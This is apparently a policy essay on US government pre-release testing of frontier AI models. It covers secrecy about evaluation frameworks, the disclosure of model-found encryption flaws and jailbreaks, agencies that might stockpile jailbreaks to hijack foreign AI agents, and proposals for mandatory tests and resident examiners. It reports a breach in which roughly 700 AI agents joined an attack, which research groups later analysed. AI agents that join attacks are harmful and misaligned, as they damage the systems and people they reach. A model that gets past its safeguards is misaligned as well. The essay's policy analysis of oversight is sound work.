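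Other discoveries, about encryption now in use, remain unpublished. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that they are separate from the lattice papers, The Record reported. The discoveries led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods. At the accord meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's view that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Reuters. Because these findings are unpublished, all but a few people have to trust the officials and the companies, whereas cryptographers can examine Anthropic's proofs to decide whether NIST is right.

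None of the incident laws would have required these disclosures, because nobody had been harmed. The developers chose whom to tell and when. They seem to have behaved responsibly, but a company in close competition might be tempted to wait until after a launch, or to tell one friendly government and not its allies.

A laboratory could face the same problem with less freedom to act. If a client's model found a way to break a common encryption method during testing, the laboratory's contract might treat the result as the client's confidential information. Coordinated disclosure offers little guidance here because it assumes a product with a maker who can fix it, while encryption standards have many users and no single maker. A good contract would allow the laboratory to warn the relevant government agency even if the client objects.

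### How much should stay secret?

Withholding the details of a working attack is easy to defend. Anyone who reads a universal jailbreak that hasn't been fixed can use it, and a published description of how a model got into a government network would help the next intruder. Publishing a test's questions also lets developers train on them. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials gave two reasons for keeping the whole framework secret: national security and that the document is still changing.

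Semafor suggests a more candid reason, which is that early access is really meant to give the government a head start on hacking abilities it might want for attack as well as defence, and that it would naturally keep these private. Semafor also suggests that there may be little to hide yet because the science of evaluating models is so immature, in which case publishing the framework would mostly embarrass the people who wrote it.

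The government's interest in attacks is also the best reason to worry about secrecy. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its job, and under the June order its director decides which models count as dangerous. An agency that learns how to get past a model's safeguards, or learns that a model has found a flaw in a popular program, may gain more by keeping quiet than by getting the problem fixed. With ordinary software, the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until hackers obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw and published the tool in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch the month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts.

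American agencies use an internal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. The process was designed for hardware and software, and it isn't clear that anyone applies it to jailbreaks. Foreign officials and companies also use American models, so an agency might want to keep a jailbreak secret and use it to hijack their AI agents.

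Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the government's work. Protect Democracy contrasts the unpublished framework with the response to the Hugging Face breach, after which OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed accounts within about six weeks. METR and Redwood worked from roughly 1,300 agent transcripts and showed how about 700 agents had joined the attack. Other laboratories could use those accounts to improve their tests, but they can't tell whether the government tests for the same behaviour. The comparison is a little unfair, because a report on a past accident reveals less than a description of a test still in use, but it does show that companies can publish a great deal about a serious security failure.

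Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to "hide how the program works". This distinction is sensible, because attackers would gain almost nothing from knowing who may submit a model, who reviews it, how the government picks trusted partners and how a company can appeal, while competitors could use that information to spot favouritism. Whether to name the trusted partners is a harder question, because a list of hospitals and banks with early access to a powerful model might attract thieves. The government could still publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry.

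Findings could become public in stages. Officials could announce within weeks that a test had found a severe flaw, disclose its general type once the developer had repaired it, and release the details once the flaw no longer affected any model in use. A government agency that wanted to keep a flaw for its own purposes would have to get permission from someone outside the agency and tell the intelligence committees in Congress.

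### Mandatory tests and resident examiners

Every federal route to officials before a release depends on the developer's consent, so campaigners want Congress to take that choice away from developers. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, asked Congress on the day of the June order to make the review compulsory. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would come close to doing so, through the NSA. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports and a government power to stop the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build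 their successors.

Some proposals would also place outsiders inside the companies permanently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for embedded third-party evaluators. A resident examiner would have a similar role but would work for a regulator and have a legal right to see records and question staff. American regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, has pointed to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as models for managing AI risk, though he expects the rules to develop through dialogue.

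Unlike outside assessors, resident examiners wouldn't have to negotiate access for each model, the developer couldn't end their contract, and they would hear about a flaw when the company's own engineers did. They would also see models that the company uses internally and never releases. But the company might not fix the problems they raised. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. An examiner at an AI company would need the power to delay a release and superiors willing to use it. Examiners who spend years in one office may also come to share the company's views, which is why regulators often rotate them.

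Opponents worry mainly about China. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes Trump and other officials arguing for fewer rules because they fear Chinese dominance in AI. Kupor has likewise said that slowing American companies wouldn't stop their adversaries. This is a serious argument against a long pause, but it's weaker against a 30-day test, which can overlap with the company's own final checks. Also, an adversary that jailbreaks an American model gets its abilities without having to build them.

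Others fear that mandatory tests would protect the biggest companies. AI Central argues that the firms behind the accord already have the safety teams, auditors and board committees it calls for, so a law based on the accord would cost them little and burden smaller rivals. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair and a vice chair of the task force, has described the leading developers' safety campaign in similar terms. The danger is real, but a law can limit it by exempting small companies. SB 53 already reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

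The most persuasive objection is that officials might abuse the power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that even the order's trusted-partner provision could become a weapon. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was already privately creating a "de facto licensing regime". The same administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military use, so a hostile review of Anthropic's next model is plausible. The risk would be greater if an intelligence agency ran compulsory tests in secret. Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge, where outsiders can question its decisions, and that seems the right condition for making tests mandatory. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would also help.

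Congress may soon have the votes to pass legislation. Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House if every member voted. Any law that makes testing mandatory will therefore need either his signature or votes from a good number of Republicans.
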